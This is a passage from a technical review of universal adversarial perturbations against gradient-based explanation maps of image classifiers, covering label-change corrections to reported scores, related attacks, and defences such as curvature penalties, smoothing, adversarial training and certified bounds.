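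On this dataset, the network also affects the score more than the attack does. With the same images and budget, random noise scores 0.079 on the fully connected network and 1.006 on the convolutional one. No attack in the study raises the score by nearly that much. Saying that a perturbation of some size "changes explanations by 0.4" therefore means little without naming the network.

### Predictions that changed along with the maps

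The UPI objective allows labels to change. In an appendix, Oskouie and Farnia give the label-change rates, which they call fooling rates, and note that raising them was not their goal. These are the percentages of test images whose predicted label changed:

| Explanation attacked | Dataset, network | Random | UPI-Grad | Per-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.18 | 5.32 | 76.58 |
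| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 3.94 | 10.27 | 92.64 |
| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.63 | 2.54 | 34.11 |
| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 1.15 | 4.78 | 30.28 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.18 | 7.41 | 60.33 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 3.94 | 20.48 | 47.72 |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.63 | 5.61 | 25.19 |
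| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 1.15 | 5.62 | 36.28 |

The last column implies that this study's per-image attack omitted Ghorbani and colleagues' condition that the label stay the same. For MobileNet on Tiny-ImageNet, only about one image in fourteen kept its label under the simple-gradient attack.

The published scores don't separate images with new labels, whose maps explain a different class, from the rest, but a rough correction is possible. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of labels changed and that those images have an average score of $s$. If the average over all images is $D$, the images that kept their labels average

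$$m=\frac{D-rs}{1-r}.$$

If the new map is unrelated to the old one, $s$ is about 1.41. For UPI-Grad on VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet and the simple gradient, this gives $m=(0.598-0.0532\times1.41)/0.9468\approx0.55$. That is clearly above the random score of 0.407, so most of the effect is on images whose predicted class does not change.

For MobileNet, the same calculation gives 0.64, below the random score of 0.665. But noise also changed 3.94% of MobileNet's labels, and correcting the random score in the same way lowers it to 0.63, nearly equal to UPI-Grad's. Any advantage UPI-Grad had on this network could be due entirely to the additional labels it changed.

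The next table applies the correction to all eight rows. The last column gives the average score that images with changed labels would need for UPI-Grad's advantage over noise to disappear among images whose labels did not change. This column does not require choosing a value for $s$.

| Explanation | Dataset, network | Random, label kept | UPI-Grad, label kept | Score needed to remove the advantage |
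|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 8.9 |
| Simple gradient | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.47 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
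| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.4 |

In five rows, label changes could explain the result only if the images whose labels changed had an average score above 4, which is very unlikely for maps of this kind. UPI-Grad is therefore almost certainly misleading in the strict sense in those rows, changing the map while the label stays the same. It is unclear whether this happens in the two MobileNet rows for Tiny-ImageNet, and only a small effect remains for integrated gradients with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

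The value of 1.41 is probably too high for the simple gradient. The per-image attack changed 92.64% of MobileNet's labels, but its average score was only 0.783. Even if the other images scored 0, those with new labels could average no more than $0.783/0.9264$, or 0.85. For VGG-16 the limit is 1.01. If the images whose labels the UPI changed have similar scores, MobileNet's remaining images average about 0.70 under UPI-Grad and 0.66 under noise, which leaves UPI-Grad a small advantage. On VGG-16 its advantage grows slightly, to 0.57 against 0.40. For integrated gradients on MobileNet, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.58, so changed labels could still account for the whole advantage.

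It isn't clear why maps for different classes are this similar. The network computes the outputs for two classes using most of the same layers, so their gradients may share much of their structure. Or the code may have taken absolute values, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, although the published formulas keep the signs. Two unrelated maps of absolute values still overlap, because all their entries are positive. If the signed entries follow a Gaussian distribution, taking absolute values lowers the expected score for unrelated maps from 1.41 to about 0.85. The per-image scores on Tiny-ImageNet, which all lie between 0.73 and 0.78, would then be close to the score for unrelated maps.

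### What this does to the comparison with per-image attacks

Label changes affect this comparison much more than the one with noise. On VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet and the simple gradient, 95% of images kept their label under UPI-Grad, but only 23% did under the per-image attack. The 52% share therefore compares an attack that usually changes only the explanation with one that usually changes the prediction too.

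The published averages are consistent with the per-image attack having no advantage over UPI-Grad on images that keep their label. If those images averaged 0.55 under the per-image attack, as they do under UPI-Grad in the first correction, the others would need to average 0.85 to produce the overall score of 0.777, which the data don't rule out. An ideal per-image attack restricted to unchanged labels would still do at least as well as the UPI on every image whose label the UPI preserves, but these experiments don't measure how much better.

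Changed predictions affect the comparison less for MobileNet on MNIST, where the per-image attack changed only 5.46% of the predicted labels and UPI-Grad changed 0.79%. With the simple gradient, UPI-Grad achieves 44% of the per-image attack's gain before the correction with $s=1.41$ and 52% after it. This supports the estimate of about half, though only for one network on handwritten digits.

The appendix gives no label-change rates for the classification UAPs, for which they matter most. With VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet and the simple gradient, the UAP scored 0.540. Even if it had no more effect than noise on images that kept their label, it could reach that score by changing 14% of the labels if the images with changed labels averaged 1.41, or 23% if they averaged 1.01. Perturbations designed to change labels often change far more than that. The high UAP scores are therefore weak evidence that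 the directions that change labels also change maps when the label stays the same.

Two measurements would settle most of these questions without a new attack. The first averages the scores only over images whose predicted label stays the same under every perturbation being compared. The second explains the original class at the perturbed image, so the map is computed from the same class score even if the prediction changes.

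The second method appears in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), which attacked Grad-CAM heat maps on ImageNet photographs with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. The paper measured similarity by histogram intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two values at each position and equals 1 for identical normalised maps. An ordinary attack on the label reduced the similarity to 0.77, and an attack on both the label and the map reduced it to 0.64. Both attacks computed a separate perturbation for each image, but they show that a perturbation aimed at the label can move the explanation of a fixed class, and that aiming at the map as well moves it further.

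### Similarity between perturbations

Oskouie and Farnia also computed correlations between the UPIs for different networks, methods and explanations, and present them as colour-coded grids. They conclude that UPIs for integrated gradients correlate strongly with their counterparts for the simple gradient, and that UPI-PCA generalises better than UPI-Grad.

The first result is plausible because changes in both explanations depend on the Hessian at or near the image, so they should share some sensitive directions. An attacker might then be able to prepare one perturbation that works against both methods, without knowing which one a system uses.

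To first order, if a perturbation has a correlation of $c$ with the direction that most affects a second network's maps, its root-mean-square effect on those maps is at least $|c|$ times that of the best universal perturbation. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means at least 30% of that effect. For comparison, two random vectors the size of a Tiny-ImageNet picture typically have a correlation of about 0.01.

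The claim about UPI-PCA must refer to the similarity of the perturbations across networks or explanation methods, not to better performance on new images, because UPI-Grad had the higher test score in all eight comparisons on colour images. Similar perturbations might transfer well, but they might also just share smooth or striped patterns that don't exploit the second network's main weakness. The direct test is to compute a UPI on VGG-16, add it to MobileNet's images and measure the dissimilarity score. The paper gives no such scores, so better transfer remains a reasonable guess.

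Oskouie and Farnia point out visible patterns in the UPIs, and some of the UAPs for MNIST resemble digits. The digit shapes are consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that parts of a classification UAP look like the class it promotes.

### What the scores leave out

Oskouie and Farnia state in their abstract that a UPI can alter the maps of a significant fraction of test samples, but they report only averages, which can't show what fraction of the maps changed.

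The dissimilarity score doesn't show whether the most important pixels changed. The study doesn't report rank correlation, top-$k$ intersection or movement of the centre of mass, so its results can't be compared with those of Ghorbani and colleagues. Only two Tiny-ImageNet pictures illustrate the effect on VGG-16's maps, and no people judged whether the explanations had become misleading. A doctor who looks mainly at the brightest region might be misled more by a change that scores 0.3 than by one that scores 0.6.

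The averages also cover the whole test set, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Oskouie and Farnia don't report their networks' accuracy, but Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so the networks probably misclassified many of its images or classified them with little confidence. Uncertain predictions are easier to change, and their maps may be easier to disturb too.

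### Other universal attacks, and larger networks

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* included a different kind of universal attack on explanations four years before the UPI. It pasted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels into the corner of each picture, covering about 8% of the picture. The patch's pixels could take any value, so the perturbation was plainly visible and far larger than a UPI. The patch had to make the network predict a chosen class while keeping the Grad-CAM heat map for that class away from the patch.

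The experiment tested 20 patches, one for each class in a standard photo dataset, against a network specially trained to produce better heat maps. For "aeroplane", an ordinary adversarial patch succeeded on 99.4% of test images, but 86.3% of the heat map's total fell on the patch. The new patch succeeded on 94.5%, with almost none of the total falling on it. Across all 20 classes, at most 3.7% of the heat map's total fell on the new patches, although they caused the wrong predictions. This attack hides the reason for an error, whereas a UPI is meant to disturb the explanation of whatever the network predicts.

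Later universal attacks on larger networks mostly aim at concealment too. Ning and colleagues designed joint perturbations that change labels while keeping maps similar, and tested them on the ImageNet networks ResNet18 and DenseNet121. For comparison, they included ordinary UAPs, which changed 78% of DenseNet121's labels. They measured overlap by dividing the area both maps highlight by the area either one highlights. For class activation maps, which combine the outputs of the last convolutional layer, the overlap with the original was 0.52 under the ordinary UAP and 0.63 under the joint perturbation. So a good part of the highlighted area can stay the same even when most labels change and nobody tries to preserve the maps. Ning and colleagues left out typical gradient-based maps because they found them too unclear.

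Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, included the simple gradient, using absolute values. They computed one perturbation for all images of a chosen class, such as one that makes the network classify dogs as geese. On four large ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on about 74% of test images on average. The overlap between the gradient maps before and after the attack stayed above 0.6. They optimised the perturbation to keep the maps similar, so a label change without that goal may disturb them more. But their result confirms that the label can change without making the gradient map unrelated to the original, which is another reason to doubt the value of 1.41.

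None of these attacks tests whether a small fixed perturbation can move the gradient maps of a large network while its predictions stay the same. For vision transformers, the evidence comes from per-image attacks. Pesce and colleagues changed a transformer's simple-gradient maps much more than noise did, with little effect on its confidence. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on transformers' attention maps, which record how strongly the network relates parts of a picture to one another. The attack spreads the attention out, steers it towards a chosen false pattern and changes the label too. Images perturbed using one transformer succeeded in 79.4% of attempts against another, ViT-B, and in 49.7% against ResNet-50. Networks of this kind therefore share weaknesses, but a universal perturbation needs a weakness that different images share within one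 network, and these results don't establish that.

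## What makes explanations harder to shift?

A proof that limits the effect of every perturbation up to a given size also covers universal ones. If no perturbation of norm at most $\varepsilon$ can move the attribution map of image $x_i$ by more than $B_i$, then a UPI of that size can't move the maps of $n$ images, on average, by more than the average of the $B_i$. The proof must use the same norm as the attack and cover the images being attacked, because a bound for the training images may not hold for new ones.

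Surviving a particular attack is much weaker evidence that explanations are hard to shift. On one of Oskouie and Farnia's MNIST networks, a single UPI moved the maps almost 1.5 times as far as the per-image attack did. Testing that network with the per-image attack alone would have missed about a third of the change the UPI caused.

Stability under random noise is even weaker evidence of resistance to universal attacks, although several studies of defences rely on it. Suppose we have two CIFAR-10 networks, and let $\bar A$ again be the average of $J_i^\top J_i$ over the images. In one network, all 3,072 eigenvalues of $\bar A$ are 0.01. In the other, one eigenvalue is 30.72 and the rest are zero. To first order, noise changes both networks' maps equally, because its effect depends on the sum of the eigenvalues. But the squared effect of the best universal perturbation is 3,072 times as large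 on the second network.

### Penalising curvature

For the unnormalised simple gradient, the map Jacobian $J$ is the Hessian $H$ of the class score. In their follow-up paper, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore add the size of the Hessian to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|_F^2 .$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $H$, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $H$ exactly would take one backward pass per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A random vector $v$ with standard Gaussian entries gives an estimate instead, because $\|H\|_F^2=\mathbb E\|Hv\|_2^2$. The product $v^\top\nabla S$ is a single number whose gradient is $Hv$, so each draw takes two backward passes, plus the pass that updates the weights.

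The penalty is $\zeta n$ times the trace of $\bar A$, and the largest eigenvalue can't exceed the trace. To first order, a small penalty therefore limits how much any UPI can change the explanations of the training images. The limit is loose, since the two networks in the example above would have the same penalty.

Dombrowski and colleagues also prove an upper limit on $\|H\|_F$ that depends on the weights and the activation function. With softplus, the limit is proportional to $\beta$. In a five-layer network, shrinking every weight by 10% reduces each term of the limit by 47% to 65%. This is their argument for weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights.

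The Hessian can shrink without making the normalised map steadier. Halving the last layer's weights halves both the gradient and the Hessian, which cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the labels and the normalised maps unchanged. The ordinary loss partly prevents this, because smaller scores make the network less confident.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested networks with up to 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Explanation maps changed least in networks that combined softplus, weight decay and the Hessian penalty. The tests used Gaussian noise, so they don't show how well the networks would resist an attack that searches for the direction that changes the maps most.

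### Larger learning rates

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour got much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate, which scales each training step (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, 2026). On a parabola with curvature $a$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $|1-\eta a|$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the distance grows, so training with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change.

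Flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the image because the first layer multiplies its weights by the image. Adding $\delta$ to the image $x$ has the same effect on that layer's output as adding $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|_2^2$ to its weights $W$. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, a larger learning rate lowers the expected top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image.

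They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and attacked each map with a per-image search. Sensitivity in the table is the largest distance the search found between two maps scaled to Euclidean length 1, minus a penalty for changes in the network's log-probabilities. If that penalty is small, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

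| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

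The large learning rate closely matched the gradient penalty on both networks, but the penalty made training about four times slower. This is good evidence that curvature depends heavily on ordinary training choices. So two studies of the same network may disagree about its fragility because they trained it with different learning rates.

However, the search may have missed some weaknesses. Mehrpanah and colleagues explained log-probabilities, and in a ReLU network a search based on the derivatives of log-probabilities misses the jumps between linear regions. They also did not test a pretrained network or the full ImageNet dataset.

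The benefit often disappears for a transformer's attention maps. Softmax normally makes the weights in these maps add up to 1. An attacker can move little weight if the weights must stay nearly equal, but if they can concentrate on a single patch, the attacker may be able to move nearly all of the weight to another patch, a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Large learning rates made attention more concentrated, and therefore easier to shift. Removing the normalisation restored the benefit for some activation functions, but the changed network can't reuse pretrained weights.

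### Averaging the map over noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, without changing the network. The two-pixel classifier shows why this helps. Darkening pixel 1 from 0.51 to 0.49 moves the normalised simple gradient from $(0,-1)$ to $(0.86,-0.14)$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, both images have noisy copies on each side of the corner, so the averaged map moves only from $(0.73,-0.27)$ to $(0.76,-0.24)$. Averaging reduces the Euclidean distance between the maps before and after darkening from 1.21 to 0.04.

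The averaged map also has a bounded Jacobian, however sharply the network bends. Suppose that the gradient's length never exceeds $M$. Before normalisation, the SmoothHess formula then gives

$$\|J\|_2\le\frac{M}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx\frac{0.80\,M}{\sigma},$$

where $\|J\|_2$ is the largest singular value. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can therefore move the averaged gradient by at most $0.80M\varepsilon/\sigma$.

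This guarantee is weak at the budgets used for UPIs. Two averaged gradients can never be more than $2M$ apart, so the bound is informative only if $\sigma$ exceeds $0.40\varepsilon$. If the budgets are Euclidean and brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ must exceed 0.16 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1.56 for Tiny-ImageNet, which is more than the range from black to white. Averaging doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier still runs on the clean image, but an explanation made from 100 noisy copies requires 100 gradients instead of one.

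### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes the network instead. For each training image, a search finds a perturbation that raises the loss, and the weights then adjust to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\bigl(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Some versions add a penalty on the distance between the maps of $x_i$ and $x_i+\delta_i$. To first order this distance is $\|J_i\delta_i\|_2$, so the penalty shrinks $J_i$ in whatever directions the search finds.

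*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) compared such training with averaging by attacking maps on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of the most important pixels that were still among the most important after the attack. TRADES trains only for stable predictions. IG-NORM penalises changes in integrated gradients, and IGR penalises changes in a map's direction.

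| Training | Simple gradient | Simple gradient, averaged | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| TRADES | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| IG-NORM | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| IGR | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Special training helped much more than averaging. Averaging even made the maps slightly easier to shift on two of the three specially trained networks. TRADES does not use the maps in training but did almost as well as IG-NORM, so training a network to resist label attacks seems to give it some resistance to map attacks too.

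Training against attacks lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Zhang and Zhu's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, normal training gave 72% accuracy, while training against multi-step attacks gave between 53% and 69%, depending on the strength and type of the attack. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette.

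Bhusal and colleagues also found, less expectedly, that adversarial training made maps more stable under Gaussian noise but worsened a second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's scores. For the simple gradient on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, this ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower is better. The ratio can rise because the scores have become steadier, even if the maps haven't become less stable. Blurring the network's internal feature maps after an early layer brought it down to 11.77, still worse than with ordinary training.

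*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes in Grad-CAM heat maps and also trains them to resemble a guide image. On photographs from the Caltech101 dataset, a ResNet-50 trained this way kept 98.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 38.5% after ordinary training, and training took about 16% longer. Without the guide image, accuracy under attack was 97.3%. The paper shows stable maps only in example pictures, and the perturbations used in training are designed to change the label, not the map.

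*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* takes a worst-case approach to a neighbouring problem: networks that rely on irrelevant details, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, mark the irrelevant pixels with a mask $m$ and penalise

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\ \bigl\|m\odot\nabla S(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\|_2 ,$$

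where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They estimate the maximum by random sampling, by a gradient search, or by a relaxation that gives an upper limit. Sampling and searching can only underestimate it, so only the upper limit supports a guarantee. Even that guarantee covers changes to the marked pixels alone, whereas a UPI can change all of them.

Ghitu and colleagues argue that limiting the gradient throughout a neighbourhood also limits the Hessian, but this doesn't follow, because a small gradient can still change direction quickly. For example, the function $\sin(100x)/100$ never has a slope above 1, yet its second derivative reaches 100.

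### Certified bounds

Wang and Kong set out to guarantee the stability of an averaged map. They draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. The balls around $x$ and $x+\delta$ overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can make the two averages differ. If the original map's length never exceeds $M$, the averaged map $h$ moves by at most $\Delta=MV_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume covered by exactly one of the two. Their theorem then states that

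$$\cos\bigl(h(x),h(x+\delta)\bigr)\ \ge\ \frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+\Delta^2}} .$$

The last step is wrong because it accounts only for changes perpendicular to $h(x)$. For example, suppose a score of one variable rises with slope $M$, stays flat, and then falls with slope $-M$. If the averaging window covers a short piece of the rise and all of the flat part, shifting it right by the length of that piece makes it cover the flat part and an equal piece of the fall. The averaged slope changes sign, so the cosine is −1, which is below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

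The correct bound is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2/\|h(x)\|_2^2}$ when $\Delta$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|_2$, and there is no guarantee otherwise. Wang and Kong's reported bounds never exceed 0.64, and any value below 0.71 implies that $\Delta$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|_2$, so the corrected formula gives no guarantee for any of their reported results. None of the 200,000 attacked images in each MNIST setting broke the published bound, but this shows only that the attack didn't find a violation.

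High dimensions make such guarantees difficult. With a radius of 3.5 and a budget of 0.5, two neighbouring balls share only about 5% of their volume for MNIST and practically none for ImageNet.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and compute a map for each copy.
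2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it has the same mark with probability above a threshold $\tau$, allowing for sampling error. Otherwise, give no answer for it.

A certified mark then does not change under any perturbation with Euclidean norm below $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. The result applies to any explanation method and assumes nothing about curvature, but it covers only the majority mark over noisy copies of the image, not the ordinary map.

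Anani and colleagues tested twelve explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. At the input-pixel level, the simple gradient and integrated gradients produced almost no certified pixels. Random rankings would give the same result with $K=30$, because a randomly ranked pixel falls outside the top 30% only 70% of the time, just under the threshold for certification. The most stable methods were RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the output, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network by fixed rules.

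A radius of 0.10 is a quarter of the UPI budget for CIFAR-10 and about a fortieth of the budget for Tiny-ImageNet. Certifying the Tiny-ImageNet budget at the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of 5.8, nearly six times the brightness range. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed certifiable attribution as future work, which seems right for gradient maps at UPI budgets.

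### Defences against universal perturbations

A defender who fears only universal attacks can train against an easier opponent. In universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2020, one $\delta$ serves the whole dataset:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\bigl(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr).$$

Training alternates between adjusting the weights to lower the loss and adjusting the shared perturbation to raise it. This avoids searching for a new perturbation for each image, but a network that resists the best shared perturbation may still be vulnerable to perturbations made for individual images.

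Sun and colleagues found that universal perturbations let a few units dominate a network's deep layers. Their 2025 method, Democratic Training, alters clean images to produce the same effect, then fine-tunes the network to classify both the altered and the clean images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and doesn't compute any universal perturbations.

Sun and colleagues repaired seven networks, and the share of images that a universal perturbation pushed into the attacker's chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by about 2 percentage points. TRADES reduced the share to a similar level, 2.2%, but lowered accuracy by 11 points. In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues computed the perturbations before repairing the networks, whereas an attacker with access to a repaired network would compute a new one.

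Neither defence appears to have a published test on attribution maps. Both train for correct labels, which leaves the Hessian free to be large. Democratic Training might still help if the features that dominate under a label attack are also the ones that let a UPI shift many maps. A more direct defence would add the UPI objective itself to the training loss:

$$\mu\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl\|I_\theta(x_i)-I_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr\|_2^2 ,$$

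where $\mu$ sets its weight. To first order, this term is $\mu\varepsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\bar A$, so it would suppress the most damaging shared direction without penalising all the others.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

A program that returns the same heat map for every picture would pass every test in this section, because its Jacobian and dissimilarity score are zero and its certified radius is infinite. Such a map could be right for a linear score, but for any other network it doesn't show how the decision depends on the picture.

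Some measured results come close to this extreme. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50, sensitivity fell to 0.00, but accuracy also fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Anani and colleagues found that simple-gradient maps taken at ResNet-18's last spatial layer were almost constant grids. These maps had very high certification rates but were no better than chance at pointing to the right picture in a group of four. Wang and Kong's averaged map also becomes constant as the radius grows without limit.

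Less extreme smoothing changes what the map measures. At $(0.51,1)$ in the two-pixel classifier, changing pixel 1 by less than 0.01 does not affect the score, yet the averaged map gives that pixel 73% of the importance. That share is reasonable for changes of about 0.1 but wrong for very small ones.

Defences that retrain the network avoid this problem, because the simple gradient remains the exact gradient of the new network. But a stable map can still highlight a misleading region, as Chen and colleagues point out. To address this, they train heat maps to resemble a greyscale copy of the picture, reasoning that contrast often follows the outlines of objects. However, this could also train the map to highlight a bright background that the network doesn't use.

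Deletion tests check a map against the network by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the prediction falls. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, adding the guide image made this fall larger on four of eight datasets and smaller on the other four. Bhusal and colleagues' results were somewhat better. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised their deletion score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49, with or without blurring. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training alone and to 0.28 with blurring as well.

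They also asked 65 graduate students to rate simple-gradient maps. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 after adversarial training, and to 3.14 when blurring was added. The students could judge only whether the maps looked convincing, because they had no way to check what the network had used. Kiourti and colleagues argue that a robustness measure should expose weaknesses in the explanation method, not in the network. By that standard, steadier maps from a retrained network are evidence of a smoother classifier, and the explanation method is still as fragile as before on any network without such training.
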